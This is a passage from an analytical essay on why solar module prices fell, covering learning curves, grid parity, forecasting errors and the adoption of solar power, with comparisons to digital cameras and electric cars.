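Here c₀ is the cost when cumulative production was x₀, and b measures how quickly the cost falls. The learning rate is the percentage by which cost falls with each doubling:

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

The cost of solar modules is usually estimated to fall by around 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, which means that b is about 0.32. Each doubling leaves 80% of the previous cost, so a hundredfold fall takes about 21 doublings (0.8²¹ is just under 0.01). If cumulative production grows by 30% a year, it doubles every 2.6 years, and the fall takes about 55 years. At 15% a year, it would take about a century.

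The formula also suggests why satellites and calculators could do so much to lower the price. At a 20% learning rate, each doubling requires twice as many panels as the one before, at 80% of the price, so it costs 1.6 times as much. After ten more doublings, the cost of a doubling has risen about 110-fold. A space programme could pay for the early doublings out of its equipment budget, but the later ones needed money from a large share of Germany's electricity customers, and then from much of the world's.

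Small variations in the learning rate make a big difference to forecasts. Nemet compared two surveys of world prices, which gave learning rates of 26% and 17%. A middling estimate of the price at which solar modules could compete was $0.30 a watt. With production growing at 15% a year, modules would reach that price in 2039 at the first rate and in 2067 at the second.

Both dates proved far too late. The price of $0.38 in 2019 was already below Nemet's target after adjusting for inflation. The learning rates were reasonable, but the assumed growth was much too slow. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that solar output has grown by 44% a year on average for thirty years. Anyone who uses a learning curve to predict the cost in a given year must also predict how much people will buy by then, which proved harder than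 estimating the learning rate.

### Does production cause the fall in cost?

A rival rule, usually called Moore's law after the similar trend in computer chips, is that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. On this view, progress comes from science, better machinery and advances in other industries, and would arrive at about the same time even if people bought few panels.

This sounds easy to test against the learning curve, but it isn't. Suppose that cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g, so that x = x₀e^(gt). Putting this into the learning curve gives:

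c(t) = c₀e^(−bgt)

That is a steady exponential fall over time, exactly what Moore's law predicts. When production grows steadily, the two rules describe the same line.

The fall in solar module prices closely matched what the learning curve and the growth in production implied. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated b at 0.380 for solar modules, a learning rate of 23% per doubling of cumulative production. Cumulative production grew at a logarithmic rate of 0.318 a year (about 37%). Multiplying the two gives 0.121, the same as the logarithmic rate at which the price fell each year (about 11%). Fitting a straight line to the prices on a logarithmic chart would have given the same answer without a learning curve.

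An uneven history of production would help to separate the explanations, since under Wright's law the cost should fall faster in years when production surges. Annual production varies a lot, but Wright's law uses cumulative production, which smooths out most of that variation. Lafond and colleagues tested both rules on 51 products and found that their errors were usually in the same direction and of similar size, with Wright's law only slightly more accurate. An earlier study had found learning curves far better than time trends, so the question isn't quite settled.

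Reverse causation is also a problem. People buy more of something when it gets cheaper, so production would rise as costs fell even if manufacturers learned nothing from making panels. Lafond and colleagues also cite research on technologies whose costs kept falling exponentially even though experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially.

The best evidence on the other side comes from cases in which production rose for some unrelated reason, such as the wartime orders for weapons described earlier. Germany's feed-in tariff is a weaker case. Germany passed the law for reasons other than a sudden drop in the price of panels, and afterward factories expanded enormously and the price fell steeply. But this is a single case, and nobody knows how the price would have changed without the law.

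If Wright's law is causal, governments can make a technology cheap sooner by buying it early, and solar panels could have become cheap sooner without Nemet's lost decades. If cost depends only on the date, Germany's subsidies paid for expensive panels without making later ones cheaper.

### Where the savings came from

An analyst can avoid this problem by examining what a panel consists of, how each part of the manufacturing process changed, and how much money each change saved, instead of correlating cost with total production. Nemet did this for 1975 to 2001 in *Beyond the learning curve* (2006). Kavlak and colleagues did it again with a more detailed model and later data.

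Dividing up the savings takes care because they overlap. Halving both the price of silicon and the amount in each panel saves 75% of the silicon bill, not 100%, and it isn't obvious how much credit each change should get. Kavlak and colleagues split the cost into parts (silicon, other materials, and factory costs such as labour and equipment), take a kind of average of each part over the period, and multiply by the logarithm of the proportional change in the factor being studied. For efficiency from 1980 to 2001, the averages add up to $12.33 a watt and the logarithm of 13/8 is 0.486, so efficiency saved about $6 a watt, or 24% of the total fall of $25.

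| Source of the saving | Nemet, 1980–2001 | Kavlak and colleagues, 1980–2001 | Kavlak and colleagues, 2001–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger factories | 43% | 8% | 36% |
| Higher efficiency | 30% | 24% | 12% |
| Cheaper silicon | 12% | 18% | 3% |
| Less silicon used | 3% | 15% | 8% |
| Cheaper other materials | not counted | 22% | 14% |
| Larger wafers | 3% | 11% | 16% |
| Fewer rejects | 2% | 7% | 7% |
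| Other or unexplained | 7% | −5% | 4% |

The two studies differ widely on how much larger factories reduced costs over the same two decades, mostly because of their assumptions. In Nemet's study, the typical factory grew from 125 kilowatts a year to 14 megawatts, more than a hundredfold, and the savings from larger scale applied to the whole cost of a panel. Kavlak and colleagues started from a factory of one megawatt and counted modules instead of watts. Each module had become more powerful, so the number made in a typical factory rose less than fivefold. They also assumed that bigger factories reduce labour and equipment costs but not the cost of materials. Their treatment of materials seems more realistic, but both results depend on limited data about factories around 1980.

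More importantly, they agree that learning from making panels contributed little to the fall in cost, which makes "learning curve" a rather misleading name. Nemet found that cumulative production predicted 98.5% of the variation in cost, but that experience on the factory floor was only weakly connected with the biggest savings. Of 16 advances in the efficiency of laboratory cells after 1980, manufacturers of commercial cells made only six. Kavlak and colleagues attribute 59% of the fall in cost from 1980 to 2012 to research and development, 22% to economies of scale, and only 7% to learning from routine production.

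Buying panels could still have lowered costs in other ways. A company builds a bigger factory when it expects to sell more, and it pays for research out of its sales. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that policies that enlarged the market caused roughly 60% of the fall in cost. They assume that half of the research was private and that it was as productive as public research. If private research achieved nothing, which is unlikely, the estimate drops to about a third. Even that lower figure is hard to reconcile with the view that cost depends only on the date.

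Some of the progress came from outside the solar industry. Until the mid-2000s, solar companies mostly used silicon that computer chip makers had rejected, and they borrowed the chip makers' methods of growing crystals and slicing wafers. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that such outside help accounted for at most 23% of the fall in panel costs.

Green (2019), in *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?*, objects that this kind of accounting leaves out a "butterfly effect", the chance meetings of people and events without which solar would probably still be expensive. A good candidate from Hacker's summary is a Chinese colonel who more or less commandeered $6 million from five companies under army control and invested it in Suntech, which became a major manufacturer. Green's objection is fair in that dividing up the savings can't show what would have happened without such events. But an industry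 with many competing firms in several countries seems less likely than most to depend on any one firm, and the cost was already falling steadily before most of those people met.

### Testing forecasts from the trend

A forecaster may only want to know whether the trend will continue, whatever its cause. Farmer and Lafond tested whether past trends predicted later prices for 53 technologies. They took six years of past prices, calculated the average rate of decline, extended it by up to 20 years, and compared the result with actual prices. This gave them 6,391 forecasts.

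In their model the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount each year, plus a random shock. The shocks add up, so a technology that has a bad year isn't expected to make up the lost ground. If a forecast looks τ years ahead and uses m past yearly changes, its expected squared error grows in proportion to:

τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from misjudging the trend. Errors in the real forecasts grew in much this way, but they were larger than the formula predicted until Farmer and Lafond adjusted it to allow for good and bad years coming in runs. At long horizons, progress was slightly slower than forecast.

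"How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" forecast that solar module prices would keep falling by about 10% a year from $0.82 per watt in 2013, with about a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013. Its formula gives a central forecast for 2026 of about $0.22 per watt in 2013 dollars. In the same dollars, the September 2026 price was roughly $0.21 in the United States, very close to the forecast, and $0.08 in China, well below it.

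This is less impressive than it sounds. The 95% range for 2026 runs from about $0.04 to $1.25, so the forecast would have been right even if solar power had stopped getting cheaper. Still, such a wide range is more useful than a narrow one that turns out to be wrong.

Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020, made by nine teams that model energy and climate policy. The projections averaged 2.6% a year, and all were below 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year. Over the decade, it fell by 80%, compared with the 23% implied by the average projection.

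Many of these models also used learning curves, but the modellers had added limits on how fast solar could grow and how low its cost could fall. The actual cost fell below several of those minimums. The modellers added limits for a sensible reason. Without them, a model that chooses the cheapest future tends to build solar panels impossibly fast to get the lower cost. However, Way and colleagues found no evidence for any particular minimum cost, and every such limit made the forecasts more pessimistic.

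Their own method applies the learning curve with error margins based on past performance. When they tested it on solar, wind and batteries, most later costs fell within the 95% range. But the test used the amounts that were later installed, which nobody could have known at the time. A separate forecast published in 2010, based on a simple learning curve, also predicted 2020 solar costs far better than the energy models did.

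These tests have a selection problem. Farmer and Lafond chose technologies that had improved significantly, and Way and colleagues point out that the great majority of technologies don't get steadily cheaper. Adjusted for inflation, coal costs about what it did in 1890, and nuclear power has become more expensive. The tests support the idea that a technology with a long record of falling costs will probably keep getting cheaper. They are much weaker evidence about new technologies with no such record, which are usually the ones people argue about.

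### Is there a break in the trend?

The end of the silicon shortage is the obvious candidate to explain the sudden fall in solar panel prices. Solar companies had relied on the chip industry's leftover silicon, but by about 2006 they needed more purified silicon than the chip makers did, and there wasn't enough. The price of silicon surged between 2005 and 2008, and panel prices rose well above their long-term trend. Silicon producers responded by building new plants, and panel prices then fell steeply. A chart that began in 2008 would leave out the earlier rise and make the fall look like a technological breakthrough.

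The fall in panel prices after the silicon shortage was mostly a return to the earlier trend, so it doesn't count as a discontinuity. Wafers kept getting thinner and factories kept growing throughout the shortage, but buyers saw little of the benefit until silicon became plentiful again.

Kavlak and colleagues estimated module costs before and after the shortage, so their figures can be used to check how far costs ended up from their earlier trend. The cost of a module fell by 8.9% a year from 1980 to 2001. At that rate a watt would have cost $1.46 in 2012, but it cost $1.08. The industry was about three years ahead of its old trend after eleven years that included both the shortage and the crash. To count as even a moderate discontinuity, the cost would have had to drop at least 64% below its previous record low in a single year. The fastest fall for which Nemet gives figures was two-thirds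 over four years, from 1975 to 1979, and part of that came from the switch to lower-quality panels.

The rate of progress has varied, though. It slowed around 1980, so forecasts made in the 1970s proved much too optimistic. It later sped up again, to 11.4% a year between 2001 and 2012. If the trend of 1980 to 2001 had continued to 2026, a watt would cost about $0.39 in 2015 dollars. China's price is about 17 years ahead of that trend and the American price is six or seven years ahead, though this is only a rough guide because it compares prices with costs. This lead built up over a quarter of a century, so it reflects a change in the rate of progress rather than a jump.

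Kavlak and colleagues suggest that the cost of solar panels fell fairly steadily because many separate improvements contributed. When efficiency gains slowed after 2001, larger factories became the main source of savings. If a technology's cost depends on one component, no other improvements can compensate when progress on that component slows, and a single invention could suddenly make the technology cheap.

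Solar module prices can change abruptly without any change in the technology. European prices rose in October 2026 after two months of falls (Touriño Jacobo, *European solar module and inverter prices rose in October*, 2026). The median price of modules imported into the United States rose by more than 40% after the government imposed new tariffs (Casey, *Price of US solar module imports up more than 40%*, 2026). By December, US prices had passed $0.40 a watt, and prices were rising in other major markets too, even though the world's factories could make more panels than buyers wanted (*US module prices reach over $0.40/W after Section 232 rules*, 2026).

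Even before that last rise, American buyers paid nearly three times as much as Chinese buyers. If the American price fell 10% a year, it would take between nine and ten years to reach what Chinese buyers were already paying.

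## Grid parity: what the threshold was and what happened when solar crossed it

Grid parity is the point at which the levelized cost of electricity from a new source equals the price of power from the grid. Solar had many such thresholds, because whether a panel is cheap enough to buy depends on the price of the electricity it replaces. When solar crossed the first of them, its growth sped up in some countries but not in the world as a whole. Many people in the energy industry had expected solar to need subsidies until it reached parity, and then to spread rapidly without them.

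### Working out a levelized cost

The levelized cost of electricity is the lifetime cost of a power plant divided by its lifetime output, both discounted to present value. Discounting makes a dollar or a kilowatt-hour count for less the further away it is, because the owner has to pay interest or could have invested the money elsewhere. If I is the cost of building the plant, M the upkeep and E the output in year t, and r the yearly discount rate, then:

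levelized cost = (I + Σ Mₜ/(1 + r)ᵗ) ÷ Σ Eₜ/(1 + r)ᵗ

The sums run over every year of the plant's life. A solar plant burns no fuel and needs little upkeep, so nearly all its cost comes at the start. Ignoring upkeep, and assuming the same output E every year for n years, the formula becomes:

levelized cost = kI ÷ E, where k = r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

Here k is the yearly repayment on a loan of one dollar.

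A one-kilowatt rooftop system in the Japanese city of Matsumoto would generate about 1,187 kilowatt-hours a year. Suppose it costs $5,000 and lasts 25 years, and households pay about 19.5 cents per kilowatt-hour for grid power. Without discounting, the system's electricity costs 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is below the grid price. At a discount rate of 5%, k (the share of the upfront cost that the owner has to recover each year) is 0.071, so the owner has to recover $355 a year. That raises the levelized cost to 30 cents, about 50% more than the grid price. The system reaches parity only if the discount rate is below about 1.2%, or if the owner expects grid prices to rise almost as fast as the discount rate.

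### Many thresholds

The table shows the levelized cost, in cents per kilowatt-hour, for a system that costs $1,000 per kilowatt, which is closer to what large installations cost now. The calculation again uses a life of 25 years and no upkeep.

| Discount rate | Cloudy place (1,000 kWh a year) | Sunny place (2,000 kWh a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| 5% | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| 10% | 11.0 | 5.5 |
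| 15% | 15.5 | 7.7 |

Solar power costs about the same in a cloudy country where investors can borrow at 3% as in a country with twice the sunshine where they borrow at 10%. Many poor countries have plenty of sun but expensive credit, so they gain less from their climate than you would expect from sunshine alone.

Grid prices vary too. A household's panels compete with the retail price, which includes delivery and taxes, while a solar farm competes with the much lower wholesale price. Japan's energy technology agency, NEDO, therefore divided parity into three phases: first with the price households pay, then with the price businesses pay, and finally with the cost of general power generation. Germany was among the first countries to reach some form of parity, in 2011 and 2012, and at least nineteen countries had done so by January 2014.

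Undercutting existing power plants is a further threshold, beyond undercutting new ones. The owner of an existing plant can't recover the construction cost, and will keep running the plant as long as sales cover fuel and upkeep. *Crucial industries could be uncompetitive without renewable power* (2026), a white paper from the American climate research centre Woodwell, uses estimates by the investment bank Lazard to compare new and existing plants. Electricity from a new gas plant costs 155% more than from one that has already paid for itself. The difference is 67% for coal and 469% for nuclear.

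A solar plant that only just matched a new gas plant would therefore have to become 61% cheaper to undercut an old one. At the 14% yearly fall in solar costs that Woodwell reports for the past decade, this would take about six years. The same calculation gives between three and four years for coal and between eleven and twelve for nuclear. Solar can thus win most of the orders for new plants long before it supplies most of the electricity. In 2025 it made up more than three-quarters of new renewable capacity, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026), but it supplied less than a tenth of the world's power. (The IEA is the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy.)

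### Why the threshold moves as solar spreads

Levelized cost doesn't account for when electricity is produced, but electricity at noon can be worth much less than at eight in the evening. In a typical wholesale market, the cheapest plants run first, and the most expensive plant still needed sets the price for everyone in that hour. Solar farms have no fuel costs, so in sunny hours they displace the most expensive plants and the price drops. All the solar farms in a region produce at about the same time, so each new one lowers the price the others receive.

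Suppose a solar farm sells 60% of its output around midday and the rest in the morning and late afternoon. If power costs 6 cents all day, the farm earns an average of 6 cents. If more solar farms then push the midday price down to 2 cents while the price at other hours stays the same, the average falls to 3.6 cents. The next solar farm would have to cost 40% less to be worth building.

Something like this happened early in Queensland, where the state-owned power company Stanwell made a loss in 2013 and blamed it on rooftop solar, which had pushed the daytime price close to zero on some days. Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026) reports that Brazil and many European countries now have too much power at midday, as Asia already did. This is the reverse of increasing returns. Each solar farm lowers the reservation cost of whoever might build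 the next one, so adoption can slow even while panels are getting cheaper.

Batteries counter this by storing midday power for the evening. At a discount rate of 5%, a battery that costs $300 per kilowatt-hour of storage, lasts 15 years and completes one full cycle a day adds about 8 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour it delivers. At $100, it adds 2.6 cents. Ember reported falls in battery costs for 2024 and 2025 that would together cut this added cost by 56%. According to pv magazine, Ember also estimates that in 2026 batteries could shift 34% of new daily solar generation to hours without sun.

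Woodwell forecasts that by 2029 solar power stored overnight will be cheaper than power from fossil fuel plants, even old plants that have already paid for themselves. The white paper assumes that solar costs will keep falling by 14% a year and battery costs by 20% a year until 2050, when solar would cost about 2% of its 2024 level and batteries 0.3%. That extrapolation is very aggressive, but the 2029 forecast is more reasonable because it only requires battery costs to fall by two-thirds in five years, and much of that fall has already happened. Woodwell's scenario includes only enough storage for a night, not for a run of dark winter days, so the threshold would come much later in Germany than in Pakistan.

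### World growth did not speed up at parity

The world had roughly one gigawatt of solar panels in 2000, enough for less than 0.01% of its electricity. Capacity then grew by roughly 40% a year, to about 400 gigawatts by the end of 2017. After that it grew by 25 to 28% a year, to between 2,400 and 2,800 gigawatts by the end of 2025, depending on the estimate. The growth rate therefore fell somewhat as solar reached parity in more places.

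New installations followed a similar pattern, with more ups and downs. The early figures in the table below come from articles by the American think tank CFR, the German broadcaster DW, and Greenpeace's journalism unit Unearthed (*Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?*, 2017). The later ones are the industry association SolarPower Europe's, as reported in pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026). The 2022 figure is worked back from that count using the growth rates for 2023 to 2025 (85%, 32% and 12%).

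| Year | Capacity added (gigawatts) | Average yearly growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 17 | |
| 2015 | 50 | 24% |
| 2017 | 99 | 41% |
| 2022 | about 240 | 20% |
| 2025 | 664 | 40% |

Reaching grid parity did not set off a surge in solar installations. Between 2010 and 2015, when Germany and many other countries crossed the threshold, installations grew by 24% a year, well below the long-run pace. The closest thing to a break came about a decade later, in 2023, when they grew by 85%. At the 20% a year of the previous five years, that growth would have taken nearly three and a half years, so the discontinuity was about two and a half years, short of the ten-year minimum AI Impacts uses.

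These figures are approximate. For the capacity added in 2025, *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (Souyris, Duan and colleagues, 2026) cites an International Renewable Energy Agency estimate of 511 gigawatts, while pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026) gives the IEA's estimate of 605. One reason estimates differ is that some organisations count what the panels can produce as direct current, and others count what reaches the grid as alternating current. For China in 2025, the two methods give 378 and 315 gigawatts respectively, according to PV Tech's *Global solar PV installations reached 647GW in 2025*. Growth rates are therefore only reliable when both years are counted the same way.

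World growth was probably so smooth because thresholds varied between countries. Sunshine, interest rates and electricity prices differ so much that solar became worth buying in some countries years before others. Many staggered national surges add up to a fairly steady total, as in the threshold model when buyers differ widely.

### The fall in 2026

After years of rapid growth, new solar installations are falling in 2026. The IEA expects the world to add 547 gigawatts, 14% less than the 634 it now counts for 2025, according to the Norwegian climate news article *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026). That would be the first fall in more than a decade by the IEA's count. The research firm BloombergNEF expects 556 gigawatts, down from its August forecast of 649.

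The main reason is that China changed its policy. Until June 2025, solar developers there received fixed prices for their electricity. New projects then had to compete in auctions, so developers rushed to finish before the deadline. They installed 111 gigawatts in May 2025 alone, PV Tech reports, which is more than the whole world installed in 2017. BloombergNEF now expects China to add 243 gigawatts in 2026, 37% less than in 2025. Part of the drop is due to developers finishing projects early, in 2025, but Øvrebø also reports that producers now have to sell on the open market for far less than they used to get.

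China has the world's cheapest panels, so this is strong evidence that cost alone does not determine adoption once solar is past parity. Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026) also attributes the fall to policy changes in the United States and Pakistan. Total capacity is still growing, though. On the IEA's figures it will rise by about a fifth in 2026, compared with more than a quarter in 2025, and solar's share of world electricity passed 10% in the first half of the year.

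### Separating cost, policy, grid prices and imitation

A household that cares only about money should buy solar panels if:

pU + sV > k(C − R)

The left side is the household's yearly benefit, which is the grid price p times the solar electricity it uses itself (U), plus the sale price s times the electricity it sells (V). The right side is the yearly repayment on the cost of the system (C) after any rebate (R). Governments, power companies and panel makers each control different parts of the formula, and the parts that changed varied from place to place.

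The German government raised s through a feed-in tariff, which guaranteed owners a price well above what the electricity was worth, so it hardly mattered to them whether solar had reached parity. Germany's boom was well under way before 2011, too early for parity to have caused it. Politics later slowed German adoption despite parity, but adoption recovered. Germany had 117 gigawatts of panels at the end of 2025 and had added 17 gigawatts that year, according to IEA-PVPS's *A Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2025* (2026), a survey by an IEA research programme on solar power.

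In Hawaii, power companies relied heavily on imported oil, and their customers paid some of the highest electricity prices in the United States. Solar could therefore compete there sooner than on the mainland, with the same panels. Shi Zhengrong, the founder of the Chinese panel maker Suntech, said in 2012 that solar power was already competitive without subsidies in Hawaii, India, Italy and Spain. In Mexico, rising electricity prices suddenly brought many kinds of renewable power to parity in 2010 and 2011. Falling prices had the opposite effect in some places during the recession of the late 2000s, when solar systems that had been at parity lost it.

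Pakistan comes closest to the popular idea of grid parity. The panels were cheap imports, and the usual explanation for the boom is that grid power was expensive and unreliable, so C fell while p was high. IEA-PVPS estimates that Pakistan had 52 gigawatts of panels by the end of 2025, nearly half as much as Germany, which had subsidised solar for 25 years. The official figure is lower, and nobody seems to have an exact count. The IEA reports that Pakistan added around 10 gigawatts in 2025, almost all of it in small systems on or off the grid. Buyers within one country face similar sunshine, electricity prices and panel prices, so many of them can reach their thresholds at almost the same time.

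The growth of home solar in the United States is harder to explain. Souyris and colleagues report that the price of a home system fell from $10 a watt in 2007 to about $3.15 in 2024. But rebates and tax credits shrank at nearly the same rate, so the net cost to the buyer stayed roughly flat from 2000 to 2024. Installations still took off around 2010. In the simplest threshold model, a constant cost brings in no new buyers, because everyone willing to pay it has already bought.

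Imitation is one possible explanation. Souyris and colleagues modelled the decisions of individual households in and around Austin, Texas. Every quarter, each household in the model compares buying now with waiting, based on the expected savings and the number of neighbours who already have panels. Neighbours within a mile had the strongest influence. The model predicted later installations better than three alternatives, including a Bass model and a version in which households don't look ahead.

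This is good evidence that something besides cost influenced adoption, but it doesn't prove that people were copying their neighbours. Neighbours often have similar incomes and roofs, and the same salesman may call on all of them. Higher electricity prices or easier loans could also have made panels more attractive at the same net cost. And a national median may hide large differences between states, since one state can offer a generous rebate for a few years without changing the median much.

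The model also suggests that a rebate's end date matters as much as its size. Households hurry to buy before a rebate expires, and the panels they install then influence their neighbours. In the simulations, a time-limited rebate worked better than a long, costly programme. The rush in China before June 2025 was similar behaviour on a much larger scale.

By 2026, the price of panels had become a minor part of American households' decision to install solar. Panels cost about $0.30 a watt, roughly a tenth of the 2024 price of a home system.

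### Forecasts that fell short

The solar projections in the IEA's annual *World Energy Outlook* have become notorious for being too low. Unearthed reports that the editions from 2002 to 2010 projected between 1 and 5 gigawatts of new solar capacity for 2015, but the actual figure was 50. The 2010 edition implied that the world would have about 85 gigawatts in total by 2017, according to DW, but it had about 400. In 2018, the world was adding about 100 gigawatts a year, but the main scenario had yearly additions falling to 90 gigawatts by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018).

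Even the IEA's most ambitious scenario underestimated solar growth. According to a pv magazine column by Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer, the 2022 version of the IEA's pathway to net zero emissions by 2050 had solar additions peaking at 657 gigawatts a year in 2040. By SolarPower Europe's count, annual additions passed that figure in 2025, even though the world was not on course for net zero.

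The IEA replies that critics have misunderstood its scenarios. In answers to common questions published with *World Energy Outlook 2020*, it insists that none of them is a forecast. The main scenario shows where current and announced policies would lead, and governments later adopted new policies. China, for example, greatly strengthened its support for solar after 2007. CFR similarly defends projections for American wind power, which were deliberately based on the assumption that a tax credit would expire.

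This is a reasonable defence against the charge of failing to predict China's policies, but it doesn't explain why the projections were flat. In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey points out that if the world kept adding 100 gigawatts a year for two decades, cumulative production would keep rising and panels would keep getting cheaper, so more people should want them. Twenty such years would raise the total from about 500 gigawatts at the end of 2018 to 2,500, or 2.3 doublings. Koomey cites a 20 to 25% fall in cost per doubling, which would make panels 40 to 49% cheaper, yet in the IEA's scenario annual purchases wouldn't rise.

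Koomey suspects that the model contained arbitrary limits on how much solar a grid could take. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why does the IEA always underestimate solar energy's rapid growth* (2017) points to assumptions about cost. The IEA's 2004 edition assumed that solar construction in 2030 would cost about ten times what it actually cost in 2016. The article acknowledges that this doesn't explain why the IEA expected costs to fall so slowly.

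The defence also doesn't cover the five-year outlooks for renewable energy, which the IEA publishes as forecasts. These were consistently too low as well, according to Carbon Brief's *How have IEA renewable forecasts changed*. They usually showed growth dipping in the first year and then continuing at a steady, lower rate. In 2020 the IEA forecast that the world would add 1,092 gigawatts of renewable capacity of all kinds from 2022 to 2026. Two years later it had raised that forecast by 76%, according to Carbon Brief's *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision*. The world added 800 gigawatts in 2025 alone.

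### Could anyone have judged it in advance?

Steady exponential growth looks like a new surprise every year to anyone expecting a flat projection. Resilience's *The Solar Transition* (2016) cites a Bloomberg count showing that the IEA had raised its long-term solar forecast 14 times since 2000. Solar's growth rate was fairly stable, but someone who followed it only through those forecasts would have concluded that it kept making unexpected leaps.

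Extrapolating past growth, a much cruder method, would have produced a better forecast. Yearly solar additions rose from 17 gigawatts in 2010 to 50 in 2015. Extending that growth rate for another ten years would have given a forecast of 433 gigawatts for 2025. The actual figure was between 511 and 664, so the forecast would have been 15 to 35% too low, while the 2018 scenario was too low by a factor of five or more. This comparison relies partly on hindsight, because a forecaster in 2015 could not have known that the growth would last, and many other technologies have fallen short of similar extrapolations.

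The trend also couldn't be used to predict where or when national surges would come. To anticipate Pakistan's, a forecaster would have had to compare the cost of imported panels with local electricity prices and guess what the government would do. The fall in 2026 depended on a decision about how China's solar farms sell their power. The IEA was right in its old assumption that policy drives solar, although that assumption looked foolish for twenty years.

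Forecasts can also be too optimistic. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer expected the world to reach 1,000 gigawatts of new solar a year between 2025 and 2030, and extending the growth of 2010 to 2015 gives about 1,270 for 2030. According to Øvrebø, the IEA now expects 632 gigawatts in 2030 and BloombergNEF 658, which would put yearly additions at about the level of the 2025 peak. The IEA's earlier, mistaken forecasts also showed a dip followed by slow growth, but this time additions are actually dipping.

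## Other technologies that took over quickly, and some that did not

Solar power grew smoothly worldwide, while a few countries adopted it within years. Adoption times vary even more among other technologies. Some replaced their rivals in under a decade, some needed half a century, and some stalled. Economists often compare technologies by the time each takes to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual market. Manuelli and Seshadri (2003), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, collect several estimates of this time. In a survey of 265 innovations, most took between 15 and 30 years. Diesel locomotives took 25 years, steam locomotives 54, and hybrid corn between 4 and 12, depending on the region. Stokey (2018), in *Technology Diffusion*, describes a 1961 survey of 12 innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railways, which took from 0.9 to 15 years to reach half the firms in their industry. A takeover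 in under ten years is therefore fast, but not unheard of.

How quickly a technology takes over depends on whether "market" means new sales or everything in use. Suppose old machines last 15 years and wear out at an even rate, and from today everyone who replaces one buys the new kind. The new kind immediately has all the sales, but it still takes 12 years to go from 10% to 90% of the machines in use. Under the same assumptions, that rise takes 0.8 times the life of the old machine, unless owners scrap machines that still work.

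### Digital cameras

Steven Sasson, an engineer at Kodak, built the first digital camera in 1975. It took 23 seconds to record a 10,000-pixel black-and-white picture on a cassette tape. Image sensors improved for the next two decades while nearly everyone kept buying film. In 1999 Japanese manufacturers, who made most of the world's cameras, shipped roughly 5 million digital cameras and 34 million film ones. Digital cameras outsold film cameras in 2002 and made up more than 90% of shipments by 2005. Their share of shipments therefore rose from 10% to 90% in about six years.

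Most casual photographers wanted sharp prints of about six inches by four. At 300 dots per inch, that takes 1,800 × 1,200 dots, or about 2.2 million pixels. Affordable cameras reached that level around 2000, and more pixels made no visible difference to a print of that size.

Price gave buyers a second reason to wait. A digital camera cost more than a film camera, but its pictures were free. Suppose film and processing cost 40 cents a picture and the digital camera costs $300 extra. It pays for itself after 750 pictures, which a newspaper photographer might take in a week and a family in three years. If the extra cost falls to $100, it pays for itself after 250 pictures, or about a year for the family. Paul David's threshold for the reaper works the same way, but is measured in acres instead of pictures.

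The pixel counts and prices of digital cameras do not seem to have changed suddenly at the time. Buyers also had to change little besides the camera, since by 2000 many households owned a computer that could store pictures, and photo shops were starting to print from digital files.

Digital cameras then lost most of their own market to phones. Shipments peaked at about 120 million in 2010 and fell by more than 90% over the next decade. Most people were no longer willing to pay much for a separate camera, even though cameras had not become worse or more expensive.

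### Electric cars

Around a third of the cars in the United States were electric in 1900, before petrol cars displaced them. Electric cars returned as lithium-ion batteries got cheaper. According to BloombergNEF's yearly surveys, the average price of a battery pack fell from over $1,000 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to about $110 in 2025, or roughly 14% a year. The price of a 60 kilowatt-hour battery, enough for an ordinary family car, fell from over $60,000 to about $6,600.

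The world's buyers have not responded with a sudden surge. Electric car sales, which here include plug-in hybrids, passed 20 million in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026). They had risen by about 3.5 million in each of the previous five years. That is linear growth, so the growth rate fell from more than 100% in 2021 to 20% in 2025. The picture within countries is very different:

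| Country | Electric share of new cars, 2025 | Earlier share | Policies and other influences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | about 97% | | No purchase tax on most battery cars |
| China | almost 55% | about 49% in 2024 | Payments for trading in an old car |
| Viet Nam | nearly 40% | | Cheap small cars from a local maker |
| United Kingdom | over 33% | 25% in 2024 | Sales targets for manufacturers |
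| Germany | about 30% | 31% in 2022 | Tax breaks for company cars, cheaper models |
| Türkiye | over 20% | just over 1% in 2022 | Much lower registration tax |
| South Korea | 11% | | Subsidy rules published earlier in the year |
| Canada | 11% | nearly 17% in 2024 | Federal rebate ended |
| United States | about 10% | about 10% in 2024 | Tax credits ended in September |
| India | nearly 4% | | More models on sale |
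| Japan | under 3% | | Many flats without parking, strong hybrid sales |

Electric cars went from about 10% to 90% of new car sales in Norway in roughly a decade, ending around 2023. Adoption in Türkiye has started faster. The government taxed battery cars at 10% and conventional cars at 45 to 80%, so an electric car could cost 32 to 64% more before tax and still cost the same after it. Battery prices could not plausibly have fallen enough in three years to have the same effect. In July 2025 the government raised the rate to 25% for some electric models. Sales dipped for a few months but were back at about their June level by December, which suggests that electric cars were by then well below the price at which many buyers would switch.

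Elsewhere, electric car sales depended more on subsidies. In New Zealand, they fell by 70% in 2024 after the government withdrew a discount. In the United States, sales in the last quarter of 2025 were 45% lower than a year earlier, though some buyers had rushed to buy before the tax credits ended.

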